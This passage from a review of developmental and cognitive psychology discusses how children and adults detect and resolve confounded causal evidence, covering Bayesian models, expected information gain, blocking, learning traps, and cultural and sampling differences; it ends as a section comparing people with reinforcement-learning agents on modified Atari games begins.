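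At the end, the experimenter asked whether the deer itched because of the cattails or the garden, and whether the rabbit's stomach hurt because it was scared or because of the sandwich. On any one morning, both possible causes occur together, so that morning alone can't show which is responsible. Over the week, the repeated event becomes the likelier cause, though every one of the foods could still cause tummy aches. The rabbit story fits preschoolers' beliefs less well than the deer story, because children of this age usually deny that feelings can make someone ill.

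Some children heard about only the last morning, so their answers showed what children believed without seeing the pattern. The table shows how many children out of 16 chose the repeated event. Both groups of 3-year-olds share one comparison group.

| Age | Cattails: last morning only | Cattails: whole week | Fear: last morning only | Fear: whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3½ | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
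| 3½ to 4 | 8 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 8 |

Schulz and colleagues give some of these results as percentages, and their test statistics imply the remaining counts.

Children between 3½ and 4 learned from the pattern about as well as the oldest children when the cause in the story was a plant, but not at all when it was a feeling. The 4- and 5-year-olds did learn when the cause was a feeling, but less than when it was a plant. The repeated event went with the effect equally often in both stories, so a learner that only tracked associations would have treated them alike.

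Schulz and colleagues modelled this with Bayes' rule. They gave each food a 0.4 prior probability of causing tummy aches and gave fear a prior of 0.1. If fear played no part, seven different foods would each have to cause tummy aches, which has a probability of 0.4⁷, or about 0.0016. So after the week, the odds that fear is a cause are 0.1 to 0.9 × 0.0016, or nearly 70 to 1. The sandwich could also be a cause, so a learner following the model would blame fear just under 80% of the time, and the cattails about as often.

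The model's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the oldest children's choices across three experiments. But those children blamed fear 50% of the time and the cattails 100%, a much larger gap than these priors produce. Lowering the model's prediction for fear to 50% would require a prior of about 0.003. Bayes' rule therefore captures the direction in which the children changed their minds, but the chosen priors understate how firmly they held their theory.

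A 50% result with two options could also mean that the evidence confused the children. Schulz and colleagues therefore repeated the story with three possible causes each morning, fear and two foods. Of 20 children, 11 chose fear, significantly more than the third expected from guessing. The children then heard about a puppy who was worried about starting school and had a sore stomach. When asked why it hurt, 70% gave a psychological reason, compared with 30% of children who had not heard about the rabbit. However, children who had blamed the rabbit's food gave psychological reasons for the puppy almost as often as those who had blamed its fear. They may have learned something from the rabbit's week without being convinced that fear was the cause, or the story may just have made them think of worry.

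The children also learned only a narrow lesson. In another experiment, 5 of 14 children who had heard the rabbit story said that worrying could cause a headache, as did 4 of 13 who had not. This is sensible, because food was another possible cause on all seven mornings.

It is unclear why the younger children ignored the rabbit's fear. They may have held the theory more firmly, or found it harder to follow evidence that conflicted with it. Work with the blicket detector may help explain this. Suppose a red block and a blue block together set off the machine, and then the red one does so by itself. How likely it is that the blue block can also set it off depends on how common such blocks are. Four-year-olds take this into account, but 3-year-olds don't. Sobel and Munro, in *When Mr. Blicket Wants It, Children are Bayesian*, attribute the difference to what children know about such machines.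 Desire is a kind of cause that 3-year-olds understand well, and they reasoned more like the older children when the machine was presented as a character who wanted certain objects. So a child who can weigh evidence about some causes can still fail to do so with a cause she doesn't understand.

### Being asked why

If young children know more about causes than they use, a prompt might help. In *Explaining prompts children to privilege inductively rich properties*, Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues (2014) gave 108 children aged 3 to 5 several sets of three blocks. In each set, one block set off a musical toy, a second looked identical but did not, and a third looked different but did. After each block, the experimenter asked half the children why it had or hadn't made the toy play. She asked the others only whether the toy had played. Then she opened a small door in the first block, showed the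 children a red pin inside, and asked which of the other two blocks also had something inside.

Children who had explained were more likely to choose the block with the same power rather than the one that looked the same. In a later experiment, explaining also made children more likely to give the same name to the block with the same power. The explanations were often poor, and many appealed to looks, such as "because it's purple", so asking children to explain did not work simply by getting them to state the right answer.

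Walker and colleagues found that explaining improved children's memory for features connected with the causal power and worsened their memory for superficial ones. This suggests that explaining doesn't just make children pay more attention, which should have improved memory for both. The researchers argue that people who explain something look for a generalization that covers it, and that causal properties usually support the widest and most useful generalizations.

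This account implies that explaining should impair learning when the broad pattern has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013) with 240 adults who learned to classify ten vehicles as "Dax" or "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could memorize the answers, or they could notice that one category suited cold climates and the other warm ones. This pattern always held for half the participants. For the others, the experimenters swapped the climate features of one Dax and one Kez in each round, so the pattern gave the wrong answer for two of the ten vehicles and people could get a perfect score only by using the colours.

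While studying each vehicle, people either explained why it might belong to its category or said aloud whatever they were thinking. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of those who explained did not classify all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When it had none, explaining seemed to speed up learning slightly, but the difference was not significant. In a later test, a colour from one category was paired with a climate feature from the other. People who had explained went by climate more often than those who had thought aloud, even when the climate pattern had misled them throughout.

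Williams and colleagues found the same harm from explaining when 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted giving, either always or with exceptions, and each individual's name and picture identified them perfectly. Explaining increased errors when the patterns had exceptions, but made no significant difference when they always held. The comparison group expected to explain later, so merely believing that an explanation existed did not cause the extra errors.

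Explaining leads people to look for broad patterns, which may not be causal. In Walker and colleagues' task, causal power was the more useful property, and explaining helped children look beyond the blocks' appearance. If the examples had contained a tidy pattern unrelated to the cause, asking children to explain could have made them more confident in that pattern.

### Causes and effects within a category

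Adults know a lot about how the features of familiar things depend on one another. In *Causal Status as a Determinant of Feature Centrality* (2000), Woo-kyoung Ahn, Nancy Kim and colleagues studied how this knowledge affects categorization. They described imaginary animals called "roobans", which eat fruit, have sticky feet and build nests in trees. Sugar from the fruit makes their feet sticky, and sticky feet let them climb to their nests. People then judged whether an animal that lacked one of these features was still a rooban. They were most doubtful if it did not eat fruit and least doubtful if it did not nest in trees. A feature counts for more if it causes the others, which is called the *causal status effect*.

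It offers one reason why people might treat DNA as more important than colour when deciding what an animal is. Gopnik and Nazzi take a similar view of kinds in general. On their account, people who call something a tiger suppose that its stripes and growl have a common cause, even if nobody can say what that cause is. The effect also appears outside invented examples. Kim and Ahn (2002) found that clinical psychologists gave more weight to symptoms they believed caused a patient's other symptoms, although the standard diagnostic manual often weights listed symptoms equally.

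Causes do not always count for more than effects. Bob Rehder and Reid Hastie (2001) found that when several features all produced one effect, people gave extra weight to that shared effect. Rehder and ShinWoo Kim (2010) showed that the causal status effect weakens as causal links become more reliable. If eating fruit always gives an animal sticky feet, an animal with only one of these features is a doubtful member of the category whichever one is missing, and people care more about whether its features fit together. Rehder and Kim also traced part of the effect to how common people think each feature is among members of the category. A cause that only sometimes produces its effect will be more common than the effect, unless something else also produces it. Part of the extra weight people give the cause may then come from its being a better clue to membership, rather than from its being a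 cause.

The experimenters also told people what caused what. A learner who has only seen examples has to work that out first, and confounded examples are not enough to determine it.

### Do people learn causes, not surface features?

Learners are most likely to go by causes rather than appearance if they are at least about 4 years old, have seen a cause at work, find it believable, and remember that a lookalike failed. Under those conditions, most children and adults will put aside an obvious resemblance, although some 4-year-olds still don't. When people have seen only how things look, they go by appearance, which is often reasonable because it is the best evidence they have about what the things can do.

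Choosing by appearance is therefore weak evidence that a learner has no interest in causes, and experimenters also need to ask what the learner believes about them. In the example of the woman with the toy, someone who knows that her dog can reach the box on the right but not the one on the left has a reason to think she cares about place. A visitor who has never met the dog sees the same toy go into the same box but may well remember the colour instead.

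## Do people notice that evidence is confounded, and what do they do?

The visitor who has never met the dog could try the toy in another box, or ask the woman what she has in mind, instead of assuming that the colour matters. But she has a reason to do either only if she realizes that the examples fit more than one goal.

### Two levers pressed at once

In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) tested whether preschoolers respond differently to a toy when the evidence about it is confounded. The 64 children were 57 months old on average. Each saw a red box with two levers. One lever made a toy duck pop up and the other a straw puppet, but both appeared in the middle of the box, so nobody could tell by looking which lever controlled which figure.

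With 16 of the children, the experimenter counted to three, and she and the child each pressed a lever at the same time. They did this three times. The other children, in three groups of 16, also saw what happened when somebody pressed each lever alone. The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box and left the child to play with either box for 60 seconds.

| How they pressed the levers | Box the children played with longer | Children who then pressed each lever alone |
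|---|---|---|
| together three times | the familiar one | 75% |
| together twice, then each alone | the new one | 31% |
| together once, then each alone | the new one | 50% |
| together, each alone (adult only), together | no significant difference | 50% |

Children usually prefer a new toy, and two of the three comparison groups did. All four groups played for about as long in total, an average of 27.6 seconds per box, so they differed only in how they divided their time. The comparison groups also make some more mundane explanations unlikely. One matched the confounded group in how often each figure popped up, and another matched it in the number of turns. In the third, children never worked the levers without the adult, so they had no chance to satisfy their curiosity beforehand.

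The preference was not overwhelming, since children in the confounded group were equally likely to reach for either box first. Most of the children in the study were also visiting a science museum, where they may have been unusually keen to explore.

Twelve of the 16 children in the confounded group pressed each lever separately while playing, which would have shown them how the box worked. But they also spent longer with that box, and a child who plays with two levers for long enough will probably press each one alone. The experiment therefore shows that confounded evidence attracts children, but it doesn't show that they know how to resolve it.

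### How much a test can tell

A measure called *expected information gain* makes it possible to say which actions would resolve it. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a learner gives the possible hypotheses the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain one has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an action *a* is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, weighted by how likely each result *d* is:

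$$\text{gain}(a) = H_{\text{before}} - \sum_d P(d \mid a)\, H_{\text{after } d}$$

Bonawitz (2009), in *The Rational Child*, describes the two-lever box as a choice between two equally likely hypotheses: the left lever raises the duck and the right one the puppet, or the other way round. Pressing both levers raises both figures under either hypothesis, so the child gains no information and still has 1 bit of uncertainty. Pressing only the left lever raises the duck under one hypothesis and the puppet under the other, so either result gives the child 1 bit of information and leaves no uncertainty.

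The same holds for the toy and the boxes if "red" and "left" are the only possible goals and are equally likely. Another demonstration with the red box on the left gives no information about which goal is intended, while trying the red box on the right and seeing whether the woman objects gives 1 bit.

### Beads that come apart

Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, used this measure to design a stricter test. The experimenters put four beads one at a time on a machine like the blicket detector while 60 preschoolers watched. For 20 children all four beads set it off, and for 40 children only two did. The children then saw two new pairs of beads, one that they could pull apart and one that was glued together. Each pair set off the machine, and the children then had a minute to play.

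If half of all beads work and a pair sets off the machine, three possibilities are equally likely: only the first bead works, only the second does, or both do. Testing one bead alone then gives an expected 0.92 bits of information. If 95% of beads work, both beads in the pair very likely do, and the same test gives an expected 0.28 bits. Testing the pair together again gives no information in either case.

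Of the children who had seen only some beads work, 19 of 40 pulled a pair of beads apart and tried each one separately, compared with 1 of 20 who had seen all the beads work. Most of the children who had seen all the beads work never separated the pair. Both groups tried about the same number of different kinds of action, so the children with ambiguous evidence weren't just playing in a more varied way.

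In a second experiment, 40 children were given only a pair of beads glued together. Nine of the 20 who had seen some beads fail stood the pair on end, so that only one bead touched the machine, and then tried the other end. Only 1 of the other 20 did this. Nobody had shown the children this method, and Cook and colleagues had not thought of it until they saw children use it in a pilot study. It was the right experiment given what the children believed about the machine, although the machine actually responded to anything pressing on it while a hidden switch was on.

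About half the children with ambiguous evidence still did not run the test. This may be because they had only a minute, and because children also play for reasons other than learning. *What's in the Box?*, a set of three experiments with preschoolers, reports that when they decide whether to explore something uncertain, they also consider the likely outcomes and whether the information will be useful.

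Whether evidence looks uncertain to children also depends on what they already believe. In *Weighing the evidence*, by Bonawitz, Lim and Schulz, 54 children aged 6 and 7 saw a lopsided block balanced on a post. Some believed that any block balances at its middle, while others knew that the heavier side matters. Children played with the block for longer when it balanced where they thought it shouldn't, so the same block puzzled only one of the groups. Likewise, a lesson can make a toy seem fully explained, which is how Bonawitz and colleagues accounted for children exploring less after being taught.

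### Poor experiments that may not be so poor

These results seem to conflict with an older literature in which even schoolchildren design bad experiments. Science teachers want pupils to control variables by changing one thing at a time and keeping everything else the same, but children often change several things at once. Many researchers concluded that children can't learn to control variables until early adolescence. *The Predictive Value of Children's Understanding of Indeterminacy and Confounding* contrasts this view with later evidence of precursor skills.

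Bramley, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making*, point out that changing one thing at a time is not always best. They gave 104 children aged 7 to 13 a box with six switches and a light that came on if at least one working switch was on. Some children knew that only one switch worked and had to find it, while the others knew that only one was broken. Each test cost a token the children could otherwise exchange for money.

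If only one of six switches works, turning on three at once halves the possibilities and gives 1 bit of information, while turning on one gives 0.65 bits. If only one is broken, turning on three gives no information, because at least two of them work and the light is certain to come on. Turning on a single switch still gives 0.65 bits.

| Children who turned on several switches in their first test | One switch works | One switch is broken |
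|---|---|---|
| aged 7 to 9 | 38% | 21% |
| aged 10 to 13 | 61% | 39% |

Both age groups more often tested several switches at once when doing so was useful, so some apparent failures to control variables may reflect an assumption that few variables matter. But they adjusted only modestly. When only one switch was broken, 39% of the older children began with an uninformative test, nearly twice the proportion among younger children. Bramley and colleagues cite a related study in which adults adjusted considerably more.

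Children who run a test may also fail to use its result. Among those who consistently turned on several switches at a time, 17 of 19 older children identified the right switch, but only 3 of 7 younger ones did.

### Knowing that one doesn't know

A child who tries each bead separately is acting sensibly, but she may not realize that the evidence was ambiguous. She might feel curious without knowing why, so researchers have to ask her whether she noticed the ambiguity.

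Köksal, Sodian and Legare (2021), in *Young children's metacognitive awareness of confounded evidence*, tested 60 children aged 5 and 6. The experimenter put two new cubes together on a blicket detector, which lit up, and asked whether the children knew if one particular cube worked or needed to know more. After seeing the two cubes light up the detector twice, 53% indicated that they did not know. When the second demonstration used that cube alone, 5% indicated this.

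Forty percent of the children explained the problem at least once, for example by saying that there were two cubes on the box. When children said they needed more information, the experimenter asked how to get it, and 23 of 30 suggested trying the cube by itself. So some children of this age can say what is wrong with confounded evidence and how to fix it. But 47% claimed to know something they could not have known, even though the experimenter gave them a chance to say that they were only guessing.

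In *Developmental Trajectories in Diagnostic Reasoning*, Moeller and colleagues (2022) tested 57 children aged 3 to 6. In one task, four bricks glued together lit up a box, and the children were asked whether they could know for sure which bricks worked. They correctly said no on 39% of trials and gave a good reason on 22%.

In the other task, a stick of two bricks, X and Y, lit up the box, and the children had to choose a second stick to find out whether X worked. One option kept Y and replaced X with a new brick, and the other replaced both. If the stick that kept Y fails to light the box, Y does not work, so X must, whereas the child learns nothing about X if the other stick fails. Children chose the stick that kept Y 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

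Children who recognized confounded evidence were no better at choosing a test. Older children were better at recognizing confounded evidence, but younger children did better on the two-brick choice. That may be because the better stick looks more like the original, and a child could pick it for that reason alone. After seeing the chosen stick fail, children were equally likely to conclude that X worked whether or not their test had justified that conclusion. With only two trials of each kind, the lack of correlation is weak evidence that the abilities are independent, but choosing a good test doesn't prove that a child understands it.

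To see evidence as confounded, a child has to keep two possible explanations in mind. Sobel, Köksal and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Longitudinal Relations Between Representational and Advanced Theory of Mind and Scientific Reasoning* that this draws on the same ability as understanding that people can have false beliefs. They gave about 200 children these brick tasks at age 4 and again at 5½, and average scores rose from 32% to 47%. Children who understood false beliefs better at 4 reasoned better about experiments at 5½, even after the researchers took language, self-control and earlier reasoning into account. The relationship is modest, since all the predictors together explained 17% of the variation, and the analysis was exploratory.

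### Adults and the rule behind 2, 4, 6

Adults can understand confounding and still fail to look for it. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learn that 2, 4, 6 fits a rule. They make up further triples, hear whether each one fits, and announce the rule when they feel confident. Many think of "numbers that go up by two" and try triples such as 8, 10, 12, which also fit the actual rule, that the numbers increase. According to *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, only about 20% of people succeed in the standard version.

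If "up by two" and "increasing" are equally likely, trying 8, 10, 12 gives no information about which rule is right, because it fits both. Trying 1, 2, 7 gives 1 bit, because it fits only "increasing". The first test is like checking the rule "red and left" by repeatedly returning to the red box on the left, which will never reveal that the woman would accept any red box.

Trying cases that fit one's own guess can show that the guess is wrong. Someone who believes the rule is "red" and tries a red box on the right will find out if the woman actually cares about the left. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* argues that this strategy can be rational, but agrees that most people in such studies don't consider alternative hypotheses. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule. The experimenter's choice of 2, 4, 6 encourages a narrow guess, because someone trying to teach "increasing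 numbers" would be unlikely to pick such a regular example.

People do much better when something leads them to think about cases that don't fit:

- When they have to discover two complementary rules, one for triples called "Dax" and one for those called "Med", more than 60% succeed. The improvement also appears when the labels are "fits" and "does not fit", so it doesn't depend on giving the second category a positive name.
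- Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, had people list the properties of the first triple and then use the opposite of each property in their tests. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with no prompt.
- In *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task*, the number sequences had practical value within a story. People tested more diligently and creatively when sequences that broke the rule were worth more to them than sequences that followed it.

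These results suggest that adults often fail because the alternative doesn't occur to them, not because they can't design a test for it. Someone who is certain that the rule is "up by two" has no uncertainty to reduce, so by her own estimate every test has an expected information gain of zero.

### Asking the person who knows

When someone else chose the examples, asking may be easier than experimenting. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, studied people's questions to decide what a robot should ask, and distinguished three kinds. With the toy, a *label query* would be "Can it go in this box?", a *demonstration query* "Can you show me another one?", and a *feature query* "Does the colour matter?" About 82% of the questions people asked were feature queries, according to Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well*.

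Lake, Gureckis and a co-author likewise proposed that people often prefer such richer questions to asking for a label. They had people ask questions in their own words to find a hidden arrangement of objects, and calculated how informative each question was.

In the toy case, a feature query can be just as informative as a query about a particular box. If "red", "left" and "red and left" are equally likely, "Does the colour matter?" and "Can it go in the red box on the right?" each give an expected 0.92 bits. But a feature query doesn't require a box that separates the cues. If the only other box is blue, on the right and also larger, a "no" to that box could be due to its colour, place or size, whereas a question about colour alone still separates the cues.

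People in these studies were already asking questions, so the results don't show how often they would stop to ask after a few ambiguous examples. Research with children suggests that confounded evidence is especially unlikely to prompt a search for more information. Köksal and colleagues compare their results with an experiment in which about 90% of 4- and 5-year-olds looked for more information when they lacked it for reasons unrelated to causes. In Cook and colleagues' study, where the causes were confounded, only about half of the children did. Köksal and colleagues suspect that children readily connect an effect with one possible cause and so feel that they already know the answer.

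## Where do people generalize wrongly, or differently from one another?

Adults, too, often feel they know the answer once they have found one simple explanation. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) reviewed where human generalization fails and found a preference for simple rules in several kinds of experiment. For example, people learn a straight-line relation between two quantities faster than a curved one, and they often treat a curve as a straight line. When a category depends on two features, many people look for a rule that uses only one feature.

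### Rats, students and simple rules

Ben Vermaercke and colleagues (2014) gave 16 rats and 24 people the same problem, which Jarrett (2014) describes in *Rats outperformed humans on this learning task*. Each trial showed two striped patterns, a target and a distractor. Rats that swam towards the target in a water maze reached a platform, and people who chose it saw a green triangle. In one version, targets differed from distractors either in how fine the stripes were or in how they were tilted. In the other, both features mattered together, so neither alone was enough to separate targets from distractors.

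Rats and people learned the one-feature and two-feature versions of the task about equally well, and then saw new patterns. When one feature mattered, the two species performed similarly. When both mattered, the rats did as well as before but the people got much worse. Vermaercke and colleagues think the people were searching for an explicit rule, while the rats judged patterns by their overall similarity to the targets they had seen. A rough rule with memorized exceptions could work well in training and still fail on new patterns. The rats arguably had more at stake, but poor motivation doesn't easily explain the result, because people did well on the one-feature version for the same reward of green triangles.

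Looking for rules also has advantages. People and monkeys learn one-feature categories faster than two-feature ones. *Selective attention in rat visual category learning* (Broschard, Kim and colleagues, 2019) found no such difference in 47 rats. Of the 24 rats whose task required only one feature, 14 still used both.

Rules help even more when the pattern is abstract. Suppose two cues each bring a reward alone but not together, while two other cues bring a reward only together. Both cases follow the rule that a pair has the opposite result from its parts. A learner who then finds that two new cues each bring a reward could apply this rule and expect nothing from the pair, or go by the features and expect a reward. In *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, every rat and pigeon went by the features in tests of this kind, while most people used the rule.

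Not everyone prefers simple rules, and using one isn't always a mistake. In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks* (2014), Donkin, Newell and colleagues taught 62 psychology students to sort lines into four categories by length and tilt. The best strategy was to weigh both features together, but a student could do nearly as well by calling short lines A, long lines C, steep lines B and flat lines D. The two strategies give different answers mostly for lines that were rare in training, such as short, steep ones. Donkin and colleagues therefore added 125 such lines at the end, much like a cue-conflict test, without telling the students how to classify them.

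Thirty students clearly combined the features, 18 clearly used rules, and 14 did not clearly do either. Some of the rule users split the short, steep lines at random between A and B, as would be expected if one rule pointed to A and another to B. Thalmann and Schulz count this study as evidence that people rely too heavily on rules. But training had given the rule users little reason to give up their rules, because they sorted 76% of the training lines correctly, compared with 79% for students who combined features, and this difference was inconclusive.

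The result also depended heavily on the test. Researchers usually consider only two possible rules in this task and don't include the extra lines. With that analysis, 89% of the students would have seemed to combine the features. The students' average answers gave the same impression, although many individuals had done something else.

According to Thalmann and Schulz, people tend to start with a simple rule and rely more on similarity to remembered examples as the examples repeat. Someone who has watched the woman put away her toy three times is still early in this process, when people are most likely to use a simple rule.

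### When one cue already explains the result

Once people have learned which feature matters, they find it hard to stop attending to it when a different feature becomes relevant (Kruschke, 1996, cited in Thalmann and Schulz). A cue that already predicts an outcome can also keep people from learning about a second cue, an effect called *blocking*.

*The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) describes the classic blocking experiment, which Leon Kamin published in 1969. One group of animals repeatedly heard a noise followed by a shock. Then both this group and a second group received the noise and a light together, again followed by a shock. When Kamin presented the light alone, the second group showed strong fear and the first group only a little, although the light had come before the same number of shocks for both. Kamin suggested that animals learn when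 an outcome surprises them, and the first group already expected a shock after the noise.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula in 1972. Write $V_i$ for how strongly cue *i* predicts the outcome. After each trial, the value for every cue that was present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \left(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\right)$$

Here λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum covers all the cues present. The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, which measures surprise. The number $\alpha_i$ measures how noticeable the cue is, and β sets how quickly the outcome produces learning.

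Suppose αβ is 0.3 for both cues and the noise's value has reached 0.9. On the first trial with both cues, the prediction error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so each cue gains 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The two values now total 0.96, so the error on the second trial is 0.04 and the light gains only 0.012. For an animal that has met neither cue before, the error is 1 on the first trial and 0.4 on the second, so the light gains 0.30 and then 0.12.

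| How the light appears | Value of the light after one trial | After two trials | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| alone | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| with a new noise | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| with a new noise that is twice as noticeable | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| with a noise already at 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

When two new cues together predict an outcome, people divide their learning between them and learn more about the more noticeable one. This is called *overshadowing*. In the toy case, someone who notices colour more than place would mostly learn about colour, even though both fit every demonstration.

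The formula cannot represent uncertainty. A value near zero could belong to a cue that has repeatedly appeared without the outcome, or to one that has only appeared alongside a better-known cue. A learner who tracked possible causes would treat the two cues differently and would see a reason to test the second by itself.

Researchers have reported blocking in people, rabbits, honeybees and snails. Yet Maes and colleagues failed to find a robust effect in 15 experiments with rodents, including an exact repetition of a published experiment. Fabian Soto objected that theories of learning predict different results for cues of the same sense and cues of different senses. According to *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, a reply to Soto, 10 of the 15 experiments used cues of the same sense. Using cues of the same sense can't explain all the failures, because the first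 four experiments combined a light with a tone and found no significant blocking either.

Overshadowing also varies. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite evidence that it diminishes with long training in some animal experiments. The formula doesn't predict this, because once the two cues together fully predict the outcome, no error remains to strengthen the weaker one. The formula shows how a learner can miss a good cue, but it predicts poorly when this will happen.

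### Learning traps

People can correct a mistaken belief about a blocked cue if they later see the cue by itself. A wrong rule lasts longer when it leads people to avoid the cases that would show it is wrong. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call such a rule a *learning trap*, a false belief that remains stable even after extensive experience.

*Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts an earlier task in which people decide whether to approach cartoon bees. In this version, approaching a friendly bee earns 1 point and approaching a dangerous one loses 3. Avoiding a bee leaves the score unchanged, but the player doesn't find out whether it was dangerous. For some players, only bees with both two legs and single wings are dangerous. A player who gets stung may decide to avoid every two-legged bee. She won't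 get stung again, but she also won't discover that two-legged bees with double wings are safe. Out of 16 bees, she approaches 8 and earns 8 points, while a player who knows the full rule earns 12.

In Rich and Gureckis's experiments, about 45% of people settled on a one-feature rule, and only about 20% learned the correct rule. Most people learned the correct rule when they also saw what would have happened with the bees they avoided. So the rule was not too difficult for them, and they missed it because they lacked that evidence.

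Someone who looks only at legs has good reason to avoid two-legged bees. Half of them are dangerous, and approaching them all would lose an average of 1 point per bee. Her mistake is ignoring the wings, and while she avoids two-legged bees, nothing will draw her attention to their wings. In a study of 75 people, Yanjun Liu and colleagues found that those who attended more selectively, especially early in learning, were more likely to fall into such a trap.

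Lee and colleagues then tested what happens when the rule changes. After 64 trials, a different combination of features became dangerous, for example two legs and double wings. Of the players who saw outcomes only for bees they approached, 21 had a one-feature rule that led them to avoid all the bees affected by the change. None of the 21 noticed the change, and 19 kept the same rule to the end. Among players who had learned the full rule, or whose one-feature rule still led them to approach the affected bees, about two-thirds noticed the change. In a second experiment, leading people to expect a change did not help.

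Similarly, in the example with the toy, a child who was once scolded for using a blue box on the right might avoid all blue boxes and never learn that the woman doesn't object to a blue box on the left.

### Children and adults

Children are less likely to get stuck this way. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) turned the bee task into a game with patterned blocks. Blocks called "zaffs" started a machine and earned a reward, while the others brought a penalty. Whether a block was a zaff depended on two features. Children aged 4 to 7 tried more of the risky blocks than adults did and learned the true rule better.

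Like adults, the children predicted that a block resembling one that lost them rewards would do the same, but they were more willing to try it anyway. When Liquin and Gopnik gave children the kind of evidence that adults usually collect, and gave adults the kind that children collect, each group learned as the other had. In this task, then, the groups differed mainly in how much they were willing to risk for information. Because children took more risks, they collected rewards less efficiently than adults, even after they had learned the rule.

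In other tasks, children and adults draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Christopher Lucas, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues (2014) showed 4- and 5-year-olds and adults a blicket detector, a machine that turned on only when two blickets were on it at once. They then brought out new objects. One of these didn't turn on the machine by itself but did when paired with another object. This means the first object isn't a blicket if one blicket is enough to turn on the machine, but both objects are blickets if it takes two. Children were more likely than adults to apply the two-blicket rule to the new objects, while adults tended to go back to assuming that one blicket is enough.

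Adults may expect more strongly than children that a cause works alone, because they have seen so many that do. That expectation misled them here, but it would be right for most light switches. Children's openness is an advantage mainly when a situation differs from what experience suggests.

### Individuals and cultures

Adults also differ in which features they use. Thalmann and Schulz suggest that people consider different features relevant because they bring different background knowledge to a task.

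Working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, may also affect how people generalize. In a 2008 study, people with less of it did better at learning two-feature categories when the criterion was eight correct answers in a row. Perhaps they were less able to test complicated rules, and so relied on similarity. DeCaro, Carlson and colleagues (2009) considered whether they instead used a simple shortcut that can produce eight correct answers without good knowledge of the categories. People who reach the same score may therefore have learned different things.

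Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli (2010) reported that children in Bushman communities in southern Africa copied useless actions about as much as children in an Australian city. But Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett (2015) found little such copying among the children of the Aka, a foraging people in the Central African Republic. This copying, called overimitation, is therefore not just a product of Western schooling, but it isn't equally strong everywhere. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from what children infer about an action and how much from how they respond to an unfamiliar adult with a strange box.

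People also differ in which feature they use to group objects. John Lucy and Suzanne Gaskins (2001) compared speakers of English with speakers of Yucatec Maya, whose nouns mostly behave somewhat like English words for materials. When asked which of two objects was more like a third, adult English speakers tended to match by shape and adult Yucatec speakers by material. Seven-year-olds in both groups preferred shape, and the difference appeared only by about age 9, long after the children could speak fluently.

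Such differences don't necessarily mean that speakers of different languages see objects differently. Peggy Li, Yarrow Dunham and Susan Carey (2009) confirmed that English speakers are more likely than speakers of Japanese or Mandarin to take a new noun as naming an object rather than its material. In an experiment that didn't involve interpreting a noun, they found no effect of language. English speakers may simply expect a new noun to name something countable. The Yucatec comparison involved no new nouns, so this explanation doesn't obviously extend to it.

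### How far the samples reach

Most of the adults in these experiments came from a small part of the world's population. Donkin and colleagues tested first-year psychology students in Sydney. Liquin and Gopnik recruited their first group of adults from a website where people in the United States do small paid tasks. Jeffrey Arnett calculated in 2008 that 96% of the participants in studies published in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialized countries.

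Low pay could also have affected the results. Lee and colleagues paid their online participants £2, plus a penny for each point. Knowing the full rule about the bees earned only 4 pence more per 16 trials than knowing a one-feature rule, and some people may not have thought it worth the effort. But those who saw the outcome for every bee were paid on the same terms and did much better, so low pay can't be the whole explanation.

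Samples like these show that adults can fall into a learning trap and that fuller feedback helps similar adults avoid it. They don't show that 45% of all people would fall into one, or that about a third of all people prefer rules about single features. Even within one country, the proportions could change with the participants' age, schooling or reasons for taking part.

Nearly all the adults who looked for explicit rules had spent years at school, where teachers reward people for finding and stating rules. Rats differ from these adults in both species and schooling, so comparing the two groups can't show which difference explains the preference for rules. Schooling is unlikely to be the only cause, because monkeys also learn one-feature categories faster than two-feature ones. Experiments with adults who never went to school would test the effect of schooling more directly.

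## How do people and machines compare on ambiguous tasks?

People are hard to compare with machines for the same reason they are hard to compare with rats, which is that they differ in several ways at once. Someone who tries a new video game already knows what a ball is, can read the instructions and goes on learning during the test. A neural network trained on that game usually has none of these advantages but may have had hundreds of hours of practice. If the person and the network respond differently to an ambiguous task, any of these differences could be the reason.

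### Atari games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) compared people with reinforcement learning agents on old Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They built HackAtari, a tool that changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. Most of the changes should make a game easier, or at least no harder. An agent that does worse on an easier version was probably relying on something the game doesn't require, since added difficulty can't explain the drop.

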